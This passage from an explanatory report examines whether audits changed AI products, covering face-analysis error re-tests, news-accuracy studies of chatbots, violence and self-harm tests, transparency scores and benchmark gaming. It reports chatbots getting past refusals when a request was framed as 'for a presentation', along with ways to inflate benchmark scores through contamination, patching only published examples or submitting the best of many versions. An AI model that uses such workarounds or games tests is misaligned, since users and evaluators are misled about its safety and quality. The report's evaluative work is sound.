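No company had received the photographs before the re-test, but the first paper described how to build such a set. Joy Buolamwini also told a committee of the US Congress that IBM and Microsoft researchers had made comparable sets (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). The companies could therefore have tuned their programs to portraits of this kind without improving them as much on other faces.

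### Did naming cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the audit had motivated the named companies to act. To check this, one would compare the two groups over the same period:

effect of naming = change at named companies − change at unnamed companies

The three named companies' average error rate on darker-skinned women fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.5 points. The change at Amazon and Kairos is unknown because the researchers did not test them in 2017. Measured against those two companies, the estimated effect of naming would be the full 22.5 points if their average error rate was already about 27% in 2017, as it was in 2018, but roughly zero if it was 49%.

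The named companies' average error fell by three-quarters. Amazon and Kairos can't have improved by the same proportion, because they would have had to start above 100% to end at 27%. The named companies as a group must therefore have improved more in relative terms. This conclusion doesn't extend to each company separately, since IBM only halved its error, and Kairos could have done the same by starting at about 45%.

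Even if the named companies improved more, naming need not have been the cause. Microsoft and IBM were in the audit partly because they were investing heavily in AI, so they might have improved faster than Kairos anyway. Face-analysis software was getting better across the industry, and with only five companies, one unusual case can greatly change an average. Word of the audit also reached the unnamed companies. Kairos's chief executive had written about it, and Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018, according to *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (O'Brien, 2019). If an unnamed company fixed its software after reading about its competitors, comparing the named and unnamed companies would understate the effect of naming.

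The audit probably did not prompt IBM to start building its new model, though it may have changed how IBM tested or finished it. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, published in February 2018, IBM's Ruchir Puri said that the company had been working on the model for eight to nine months. That puts the start around May or June 2017, months before the notice. Puri said the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", though IBM had set out to address Buolamwini's questions and had used her benchmark as a check. IBM had some reason to say that it was already fixing the problem, but a new model with a different design and half a million training images would be hard to build in 66 days.

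The evidence that the audit had an effect is stronger for Microsoft. On June 26, 2018, Microsoft announced an update meant to fix the defect the audit had found, acknowledged "recent concerns" about it, and linked to the Gender Shades project. The company had expanded its training and test data, begun collecting more images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It reported cutting errors for darker-skinned people by up to 20 times. The re-test found about a 14-fold reduction for darker-skinned women, which broadly supports the claim.

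Megvii improved the most in percentage points, but it also said the least about the audit. Raji and Buolamwini found little public engagement from the company, though they searched only English-language sources. Megvii released its new version one day after Microsoft's. The timing fits Raji and Buolamwini's suggestion that naming competitors together puts pressure on each of them, but one day is too short for Megvii to have built its update in response to Microsoft's. Without a statement or internal records, nobody outside the company can tell whether the audit influenced the update.

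Amazon's and Kairos's programs misclassified no lighter-skinned men but did badly on darker-skinned women. General progress could evidently make a program excellent for one group without fixing it for another. Large improvements on darker-skinned women are therefore more likely to reflect deliberate work on that problem, although that work may not have begun with the audit.

After the first paper, Buolamwini spoke with people at various companies, not only those she had tested. At some, junior staff had seen signs of trouble but senior managers had not made it a priority. One head of quality assurance regretted not testing on darker-skinned faces, which would have taken more effort than the company thought necessary to sell the product. A published failure could strengthen such employees' case inside the company, but these accounts are anonymous and don't establish that it did so at Microsoft,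 IBM or Megvii.

Better data could have separated the explanations:

| Missing data | Expected result if naming caused the fixes | Expected result if companies were improving anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's and Kairos's scores in 2017 | Little improvement by 2018 | Improvement similar to that of the named companies |
| Monthly scores for all five from early 2017 | A sharper fall at the named companies after December 2017 | A steady fall that began before the notice |
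| Scores for many companies, some named at random | More improvement among those named | Similar improvement in both groups |
| Dated engineering plans and budgets | New work, or more of it, after the notice | The same work already planned and funded |

Naming companies at random would be the most convincing, but researchers would have to withhold some companies' bad results from the public, at least for a while. It would be easier to test a few extra companies at the start and keep their scores for later comparison, though those companies would still need to resemble the named ones.

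### Amazon disputes the method

Amazon reacted with much more hostility than IBM and Microsoft. In January 2019, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, called the re-test, which covered Amazon's Rekognition product, "misleading" in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's first objection was that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. The two features use different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about press coverage. The distinction is real, because an error rate for guessing gender does not measure how often police software will pick out the wrong suspect.

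Other researchers thought Amazon was using the distinction to dismiss a relevant warning. In April 2019, a group that included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argued that bias in one system was reason for concern about the other, and asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. Metz and Singer, in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*, counted at least 25 signatories, and by June there were more than 70. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later tested 189 face-recognition programs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. These results supported the general concern about recognition but did not provide the missing figure for Amazon's product.

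Wood also objected that the researchers had not disclosed a confidence threshold, the level below which a customer should ignore a result. Amazon recommended 99% for police work. The threshold can greatly change the error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, against 17.0% in the re-test, because it counted only answers above 99% confidence. But a strict threshold can also hide a problem. IBM's program was least confident about darker-skinned women in the first audit, so a strict threshold would probably discard more answers for them than for any other group. A fair report would give both the error rate and the share of faces left without an answer. Customers may also ignore the recommended threshold. Biometric Update reported that a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition said it set none, though an analyst there told O'Brien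 that a human made the final decision.

Finally, Wood said the version tested in August 2018 was out of date because Amazon had made significant improvements in November. Amazon's test of the new version used 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy at classifying gender. The objection about dates is fair, since the paper came out two months after the update. But Wood published no error rates or images from Amazon's test, and ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru had warned that a sample of lighter-skinned Black people could miss failures on those with darker skin.

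Amazon may therefore have fixed its product after the August test, perhaps partly because of Buolamwini's email, even while it attacked the research. Raji and Buolamwini's 2023 revision of their paper still gave only the August 2018 score for Amazon. A test of the November version on the same portraits would have been useful.

### What happened to the products later

The audit continued to have influence after the software updates. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and then-Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville restricted or banned the technology. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial justice, IBM left the face-recognition market and shut down the API. Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police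 until there was a federal law. The audit had helped make facial recognition a political issue, but it deserves only part of the credit for these decisions, which came more than two years later and amid the protests.

Some of the responses created new problems. To help make face analysis fairer, IBM built a dataset of a million Flickr photographs, but the people who had uploaded them could not have consented to that use. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) warned that well-intentioned audits can harm the people they are meant to protect. A more accurate program may also be more useful for surveillance, including of the people it used to misclassify, but it will still score better on an audit that reports only error rates.

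### Why this defect was relatively easy to fix

The companies had one clearly defined failure to fix, which was that their programs misclassified darker-skinned women. More varied training data was an obvious remedy. Engineers could fix the problem without making the product worse for other groups, and doing so also reduced overall error. A chatbot company may face a harder choice, for example if stricter safeguards also block harmless questions.

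The researchers could also run the same portraits through a new version, and the correct answers had not changed. Because businesses bought the API itself, the companies could not object that the researchers had tested a developer tool instead of the actual product.

The first audit covered only three companies, so readers could easily remember who had done badly, and each company could see its competitors' scores. The companies also had seven weeks' private notice, which gave them time to prepare a constructive reply. IBM had a new version ready for the conference, and Buolamwini presented its improved results along with the original ones. Giving notice was fair and probably encouraged cooperation, but it makes the effect of publicity harder to isolate, because a company that fixes its product after a private warning might have done so even if the researchers had never named it publicly.

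## Have AI companies changed their chatbots after academic tests?

AI companies often announce improvements after a critical test, but outsiders seldom check them. Broadcasters and campaign groups, not universities, have run most of the re-tests that exist. Four questions, each harder to satisfy than the last, form a ladder of evidence for comparing the cases:

1. Does the company say it changed the chatbot?
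2. Does a re-test show that the chatbot's behavior changed?
3. Did the behavior change more than the general improvement of AI models would explain?
4. Does the change hold on new questions, which the company's engineers had not seen?

A re-test can show whether a company did what it promised. Comparing the change with general progress helps avoid crediting the test for an upgrade that was coming anyway, and new questions can expose a patch that covers only the published examples. Even a company that satisfies all four questions may have acted because of a lawsuit, so the questions help assess how solid a change is, but not what caused it. Gender Shades does fairly well on the first three, although its re-test used the same photographs, and the evidence for chatbots is weaker.

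### News answers: the BBC and the EBU

Broadcasters ran the best-documented re-test of chatbots. In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, telling them to use BBC articles where possible. Owen (2025) reported that the BBC gave the assistants access to its website during the test and had its journalists with expertise in each topic review the answers. After publishing the results in February 2025, the BBC worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, on a larger study, in which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the same four assistants in late May and early June.

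Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it put opinions in the broadcaster's mouth. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the 2,709 answers had a significant issue on at least one of these. That figure can't be set against the BBC's first result, because it covers 14 languages and many other broadcasters. The EBU therefore compared the BBC's own answers from the two rounds, 362 in the first and 237 in the second:

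| Significant issue in answers to BBC questions | December 2024 (%) | May–June 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, all four assistants | 51 | 37 |
| Accuracy, all four | 31 | 25 |
| Accuracy, Gemini only | 46 | 25 |
| Too little context, all four | 22 | 13 |
| Opinion mixed with fact, all four | 12 | 3 |
| Sourcing, Copilot only | 27 | 10 |

If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the 14-point fall would be about 8 points. The real margin is somewhat wider, because four assistants answered each question and a hard question could lead all of them to make mistakes. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, and the assistants probably did get better at answering the BBC's questions.

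The chatbots may have improved for reasons unrelated to the BBC's tests. Several other things changed between the rounds, including the products: the BBC used ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro in the first round and free versions in the second. That switch could have made the measured improvement smaller or larger than the real one. If free versions do worse, as one might expect, the real improvement was larger than 14 points. But when the Tow Center tested AI search tools in early 2025, it found that paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones.

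The questions changed too, with the second round covering events after December 2024, such as the Myanmar earthquake. Some questions were much harder than others. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers in the EBU study about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A slightly easier mix of questions could lower the average rate of significant issues without any change in the assistants. But because the questions were new, no company could have produced the fall by patching the BBC's old examples.

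Ordinary model upgrades may explain much of the gain in accuracy. The share of Gemini's answers with accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. If each assistant gave about a quarter of the answers, that drop accounts for about five of the six percentage points by which the overall share fell. Google had by then made Gemini 2.5 Flash the default, a model that did not exist when the BBC ran its first test. ChatGPT used GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve. Two assistants are limited evidence, but the results fit the explanation that accuracy rose when a company released a better model, regardless of broadcasters' complaints.

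As with Gender Shades, there are no earlier scores for products the study didn't name, so it is unclear whether they improved just as much. The companies' replies don't settle whether the study prompted the improvements either. OpenAI told the BBC that it had worked with partners to make its citations more accurate and would keep improving search, according to Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy*. That is consistent with the re-test, in which ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity all improved on sourcing, with significant sourcing issues in 10% to 15% of their answers. But the work OpenAI described had already begun when the study came out. Gemini's sourcing stayed about as bad as before, with significant issues in 47% of its answers, even though the BBC had publicly criticized Google too. In the wider EBU study, the figure for Gemini was 72%.

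Along with the second study, the EBU published a toolkit for developers that lists the kinds of error to fix and describes what a good answer looks like. It called continued monitoring essential (EBU, 2025) and said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round appears to have followed. When the EBU called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure from the year before.

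Newer tests of news answers can't fill the gap, because they measure other things. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in which Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The study differed from the EBU's in its subject, its scoring and two of its four chatbots, so the EBU's 45% and Forum AI's 90% don't show that chatbots became twice as bad in a year.

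### Citations in AI search

The Tow Center's study for Columbia Journalism Review is the closest university counterpart to the BBC's work. The researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten picked at random from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They used only excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original article within the first three results.

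Together, the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. They usually guessed instead of admitting that they could not find the article, and some invented links or cited copies on other sites. Licensing content to an AI company did not guarantee that the company's chatbot would cite the publisher correctly. Of the companies, only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings.

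The Tow Center had tested ChatGPT alone a few months earlier and found similar problems, so ChatGPT's second poor result is some evidence that being named in the first test had not led to a fix. A re-test of all eight tools would be easy to design. The researchers could draw new excerpts from the same publishers, which would keep the difficulty about the same and prevent companies from preparing for particular questions. Without a re-test, nobody can say whether the tools have improved on this task.

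The Tow Center study came out on March 6, 2025, between the BBC's two rounds of testing, and it criticized the citations of the same four assistants. If public criticism did prompt the later improvement in sourcing, the Tow Center's criticism is about as likely a cause as the BBC's.

### What companies said about the violence test

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN published a test of whether chatbots would help a teenager plan a violent attack. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the US and Ireland and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, on ten chatbots. On average, the chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity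 helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

Meta, Google and OpenAI all said that things had changed since the tests, but their claims differed. In *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, a Guardian report that the Irish Examiner carried, Google pointed out that the tests had used an older model, which no longer powered Gemini, though a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Meta said it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", which could mean anything from blocking a few prompts to retraining the system. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and also said it had since strengthened its model's safeguards and its detection and refusal of violent requests. OpenAI's claim is the easiest of the three to check because it is about the model's behavior, but the company gave no figures to support it.

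CCDH has not published a re-test, but the McGill University study of harmful content offers a partial check because it covered some of the same products in May and June 2026. Meta AI's app rarely complied in that study, and a filter blocked most of the conversations. The two scores can't be compared directly, because CCDH counted any usable help with violence, while the McGill researchers counted only full compliance and tested many kinds of harmful request. Even so, an app with a filter that strict would be unlikely to help in 97% of CCDH's scenarios, so Meta quite plausibly changed something substantial, whether or not CCDH was the reason.

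The McGill results also make Google's reply look weaker, because Gemini's app complied in most of the conversations months after Google had replaced the model that CCDH tested. ChatGPT's app complied in well under half, whereas it had helped in 61% of CCDH's cases. The lower rate fits OpenAI's claim, but it could just as easily come from differences between the two tests.

In an earlier case, from 2023, two European nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat, the forerunner of Copilot, about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of the answers contained factual errors. Microsoft said it would address the problems, but when the groups took another sample a month later, they found that little had changed. A month may be too short for a fix that requires retraining a model, but the result still shows why a company's promise should count for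 little until someone repeats the test.

### Self-harm and delusions: ChatGPT gets worse, then better

A new model can also do worse than the one it replaces. In 2025, CCDH researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. ChatGPT refused some requests, but the researchers could get around a refusal by saying the information was "for a presentation" or for a friend, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people with suicidal thoughts to contact professionals or people they trust.

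OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with a new approach to risky requests that it called "safe completions". CCDH then put the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 52 prompts and GPT-5 to 63, according to Futurism. GPT-5 agreed, for instance, to write a fictional suicide note that GPT-4o had refused to write. Kaun (2026), in a presentation for CCDH, gives the rates as 43% for GPT-4o and 53% for GPT-5, and adds that GPT-5 invited the user to continue in 99% of replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

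The nine-point rise in harmful answers may be due to chance. By the formula for shared prompts, a difference of that size on 120 prompts exceeds the margin of error only if the two models' results differed on about 32 prompts or fewer. The jump in invitations to continue is far too large to be due to chance. CCDH campaigns for regulation and chose the prompts, so it is not a neutral judge of what counts as harmful. But it applied the same standard to both models, and GPT-5 was no safer by that standard.

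CCDH also reported 20 harmful answers directly to OpenAI. It got one response, which did not address the harmful content or promise any change, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Security researchers generally get better results when they privately report technical flaws, such as a trick that makes a chatbot leak private data. The company rarely disputes that a leak is a flaw, and the researcher can confirm the repair by trying the trick again. By contrast, whether a fictional suicide note counts as a flaw depends on the company's own policy.

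In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 and published before-and-after scores from its own tests. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The scores below, on which higher is better, come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a system card being the safety document that a company publishes with a model:

| Category of test | August 2025 model (%) | October 2025 model (%) | Change in failures |
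|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3 | 92.6 | −90% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7 | 97.6 | −95% |
| Exploitative sexual content | 78.5 | 91.0 | −58% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4 | 93.3 | −47% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3 | 70.6 | −15% |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 | +12% |

OpenAI removed at least nine-tenths of the failures on mental health and emotional reliance, but only 15% of those on threatening harassment, where the August model also had plenty of room for improvement. General progress would probably have raised all the scores by roughly similar proportions, so the uneven gains are good evidence that the company worked on particular problems and made headway, at least on its own tests.

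The size of the improvement depends on the measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that human experts found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. That is far smaller than the 90% gain in the table, partly because the comparison is with a different older model. OpenAI also reported a 65% to 80% reduction in undesirable answers across psychosis, self-harm and emotional dependence. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* presented that range alongside a study that had reached a much less favorable conclusion about GPT-5. The product changed so much between August and October that such a disagreement can depend on which month's version each side tested.

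The delusion study provides independent evidence that the improvement was real. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 Instant scored far lower for risk than GPT-4o in a conversation that OpenAI had not written. The researchers did not test the August version of GPT-5, so the result can't show how much the October update contributed, but it suggests that OpenAI's gains extend beyond its own test questions.

OpenAI says it consulted more than 170 mental health professionals for this work. It was also facing press reports of users with delusions and, from August 2025, a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide. Academic research may have influenced the professionals or the engineers, but it was one pressure among several. For chatbots, it is hard to find a company announcement that credits a particular university study for a change, as Microsoft's did with Gender Shades.

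Newer models also don't always change in the direction researchers would like. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou asked successive generations of AI models the same medical questions and counted how often the answers included a warning that the model was no substitute for a doctor. The share fell from 26% among 2022 models to about 1% among 2025 models. Companies may have dropped the warnings because the models had become more accurate, or because users found the warnings tiresome. If a study had led a company to keep its warnings while its competitors dropped theirs, a before-and-after comparison of that company's models would miss the effect.

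### Disclosure: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The clearest case of companies responding to a university benchmark involves what they disclose, not how their chatbots answer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals where its training data came from, how much energy it used, or how it enforces its usage rules. The score depends only on what a company publishes, so a company whose chatbot gives bad answers could still score 100.

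For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the researchers collected public information on ten companies, and the average score was 37. For the second, in May 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise to the new procedure, because companies could now earn points for information they had never published before. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

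The cause is unusually easy to identify because the companies disclosed these facts in reports they wrote for the index. Without it, they are very unlikely to have published them in that form at that time. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. No test of chatbot answers has produced such direct evidence of influence. But disclosing a fact takes much less work than fixing a model, and several companies earned points on human labor simply by clarifying that they had not used any to create training data.

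In 2025 the average fell back to about 40, but the method had changed in three ways. The researchers replaced many of the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and how people use the models. They scored 13 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Several companies declined to submit reports, so the researchers gathered the information for six of them. Any of these changes could lower the average even if no company became more secretive.

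Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores also fell unevenly. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Tougher indicators alone probably wouldn't have lowered Meta's score so much more than Amazon's. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history.

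Changing the indicators was also useful because companies had got used to the old ones. If the 2024 reports had reflected a general commitment to openness, most of the returning companies should have done fairly well on the new indicators too, but many did not. Wan and colleagues also found that five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. If so, a public ranking may raise the lowest scores among well-known companies without giving any company a reason to lead, although it did not raise the score of xAI, which got 14.

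One of the lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalized the scores by then, Klyman did no further work on the project, and a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### The cases on the ladder

No chatbot case satisfies all four conditions on independent evidence. The table gives the evidence for each, including the face-analysis audit for comparison.

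| Case | Company says it changed | Re-test shows change | More than general progress | Holds on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades, face analysis | Yes, IBM and Microsoft | Yes, large improvement | Probably, for the three companies together | Not tested |
| BBC and EBU, news answers | OpenAI, on citations | Yes, 51% to 37% | Unknown; no comparison group | Probably, but difficulty may differ |
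| Tow Center, citations | No specific claim | No full re-test | Unknown | Unknown |
| CCDH and CNN, violence | Yes, Meta, Google and OpenAI | No re-test | Unknown | McGill results fit a change at Meta, not at Google |
| AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, elections | Microsoft promised to | Little change after a month | No | No improvement to test |
| CCDH, self-harm, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Yes, OpenAI announced a new approach | No improvement, possibly worse | No | No improvement to test |
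| OpenAI's mental health update | Yes | Only on OpenAI's own tests | Yes, on those tests | Delusion study fits |
| Transparency index, disclosure | Yes, in reports to the index | Yes, 37 to 58 | Yes, companies disclosed for the index | Mostly not, 40 in 2025 |

OpenAI's mental health update offers the strongest evidence that a chatbot improved, but it has the weakest link to any outside test. The transparency index has the strongest link between a test and a company's conduct, though that conduct didn't include changing a chatbot. To link a test to a better chatbot, a university would need to plan a re-test before publishing its first result, with new questions of equal difficulty and a few unnamed products for comparison.

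### Company test suites and regulators

Academic tests can also influence chatbots without any announcement, when companies run the tests on new models before release. One example is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that researchers at New York University published in 2022. Many of its questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. A model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of answering that it can't know. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported BBQ results in system cards, so an academic team's definition of bias has become part of how both companies check their products.

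Outsiders can easily verify that a company has adopted a test in this way, but it is harder to tell whether the test changed the product. A company may run a test and ignore the result, or it may find a problem and fix it before release, leaving no public evidence that the test helped. System cards would be more informative if companies also reported the scores of earlier versions and what they changed in response.

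Regulators have taken up some of the same concerns as outside testers, and unlike researchers, they can compel a company to answer. In March 2024, three months after the nonprofits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics published their results, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms and search engines, to ask Microsoft about the risks of generative AI in Bing, including false answers that could mislead voters. The reply didn't satisfy the Commission, so in May it issued a legally binding demand and threatened fines if Microsoft failed to respond. The Commission's concerns closely matched the nonprofits' findings, but that doesn't prove the study prompted the demand.

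Wan and colleagues write that the first edition of the transparency index also influenced the transparency requirements for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. They are describing the influence of their own project, so an independent account would be more convincing. But if they are right, this could matter more than the rise in scores, because a law can require companies to disclose information they could withhold from researchers.

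Other testers are also asking for legal backing. The EBU and its members are pressing European regulators to enforce existing laws on the integrity of information, and CCDH wants the EU to bring all chatbots under the Digital Services Act and treat the largest like very large search engines. In the US, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) notes a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots. It also warns, based on the history of social media, that companies' voluntary commitments have done little to prevent harm.

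## Can a company raise its score without improving its product?

A chatbot's score can rise in three ways without its answers to ordinary users improving. Test questions can get into the model's training data, so that it repeats memorized answers instead of working them out. The company can fix only the chatbot's answers to the published examples. Or it can enter a version of the model that suits the test and give the public a different one. Carmakers have similarly designed for particular crash tests, and hospitals for rating formulas. Any of the three methods could satisfy the first two questions on the ladder of evidence, because the company can truthfully announce a change and a re-test with the old questions will seem to confirm it.

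### Fixing only the published examples

Suppose researchers draw 200 prompts at random from a large pool, test a chatbot on all of them, publish 100 and keep the other 100 private. The chatbot fails on 40 prompts in each half. The company then writes a special rule for each of the 40 published failures without changing the model.

| Prompts | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 published | 40 | 0 |
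| 100 fresh | 40 | 40 |
| All 200 | 80 | 40 |

Suppose a chatbot fails on 40% of 100 published prompts and 40% of 100 fresh ones, and the company then adds special rules that fix only the published prompts. A re-test on the published prompts would show no failures, and a re-test on all 200 would wrongly suggest that the company had halved its failures. The drop in the failure rate on fresh prompts, here zero, estimates the real improvement. Subtracting it from the drop on published prompts gives the effect of the special rules, here 40 percentage points. If the published prompts make up one in every 10,000 user messages, the rules lower the failure rate that users experience by only 0.004 percentage points.

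It is hard in practice to tell whether a company has fixed a problem or only the published examples of it. In January 2026, the Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. People with serious liver disease could have wrongly concluded they were healthy, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*. Google removed the summaries for the questions the newspaper had named, but slightly different wordings still produced them, as TechSpot reported. Hours after the Guardian's story appeared, those wordings stopped producing summaries too, according to TechBriefly (2026). Google may have dealt with the whole topic or just blocked more phrases. A tester would need to try unpublished wordings to find out.

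### Test questions in the training data

A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Once researchers post a benchmark online, other people copy it into code repositories, papers and forums, and a company may collect it without noticing. This is called contamination. It is likely even when developers act in good faith, according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks.

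Researchers can also give a company the test questions. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) identified 212 relevant papers from roughly the first year of ChatGPT, 90 of which used the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's policy at the time was that it could train on conversations there, though not on requests sent through the API, and the review found no sign that any of the researchers had opted out. The 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and some also supplied the correct answers.

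The 4.7 million figure is an estimate of exposure, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that material the company trained on. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had used a whole dataset unless the paper mentioned a sample. Testing a chatbot through its chat interface comes closer to what the public gets, but under a policy like OpenAI's, it also gives the company more freedom to train on the questions.

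Some models recite test questions they saw in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which companies later train into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in one coding benchmark, including a typo, and 85% of a set of science questions. Its average over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four at 85.2, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers marked every leaked question wrong. That correction is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway, but it also misses any question that the model had seen and did not recite.

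Contamination does less damage to rankings when it affects all the models about equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original questions and again on reworded ones with the same meaning. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can also catch cheating, since among models that other researchers had deliberately trained on a math test's questions, one fell 10 places and another 17 when the wording changed. However, the 47 models are from the Llama 3 generation or earlier, and ERNIE's fall from first to last suggests that some newer models are far more contaminated than their rivals.

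Contamination is a problem for re-tests even when it affects every company equally. A comparison made on one day can still rank the companies correctly, but contamination raises all the scores over time, so every company appears to have responded to criticism.

The size of the rise is hard to estimate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and then on slightly modified versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 exam questions to refer to things indirectly, and six models' scores fell by an average of 7 points. Some of these drops may have occurred because the altered versions were harder.

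Companies also recognize the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that a public coding benchmark the company had released 18 months earlier is "increasingly contaminated" and recommends another.

A company can raise its score on a test of behavior without improving its product, even though such tests usually have no answer key to memorize. A model trained on the published delusion study could learn to respond well to Lee and still go along with a user whose delusion takes a different form.

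### Choosing the version that takes the test

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard that began as an academic project. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and puts its chance of beating model j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

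*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that companies could test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said their experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

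Picking the best of several scores inflates the result because each score is partly luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten versions will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2. A company that tests 27 versions therefore gains about 20 points if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 100 if it is 50.

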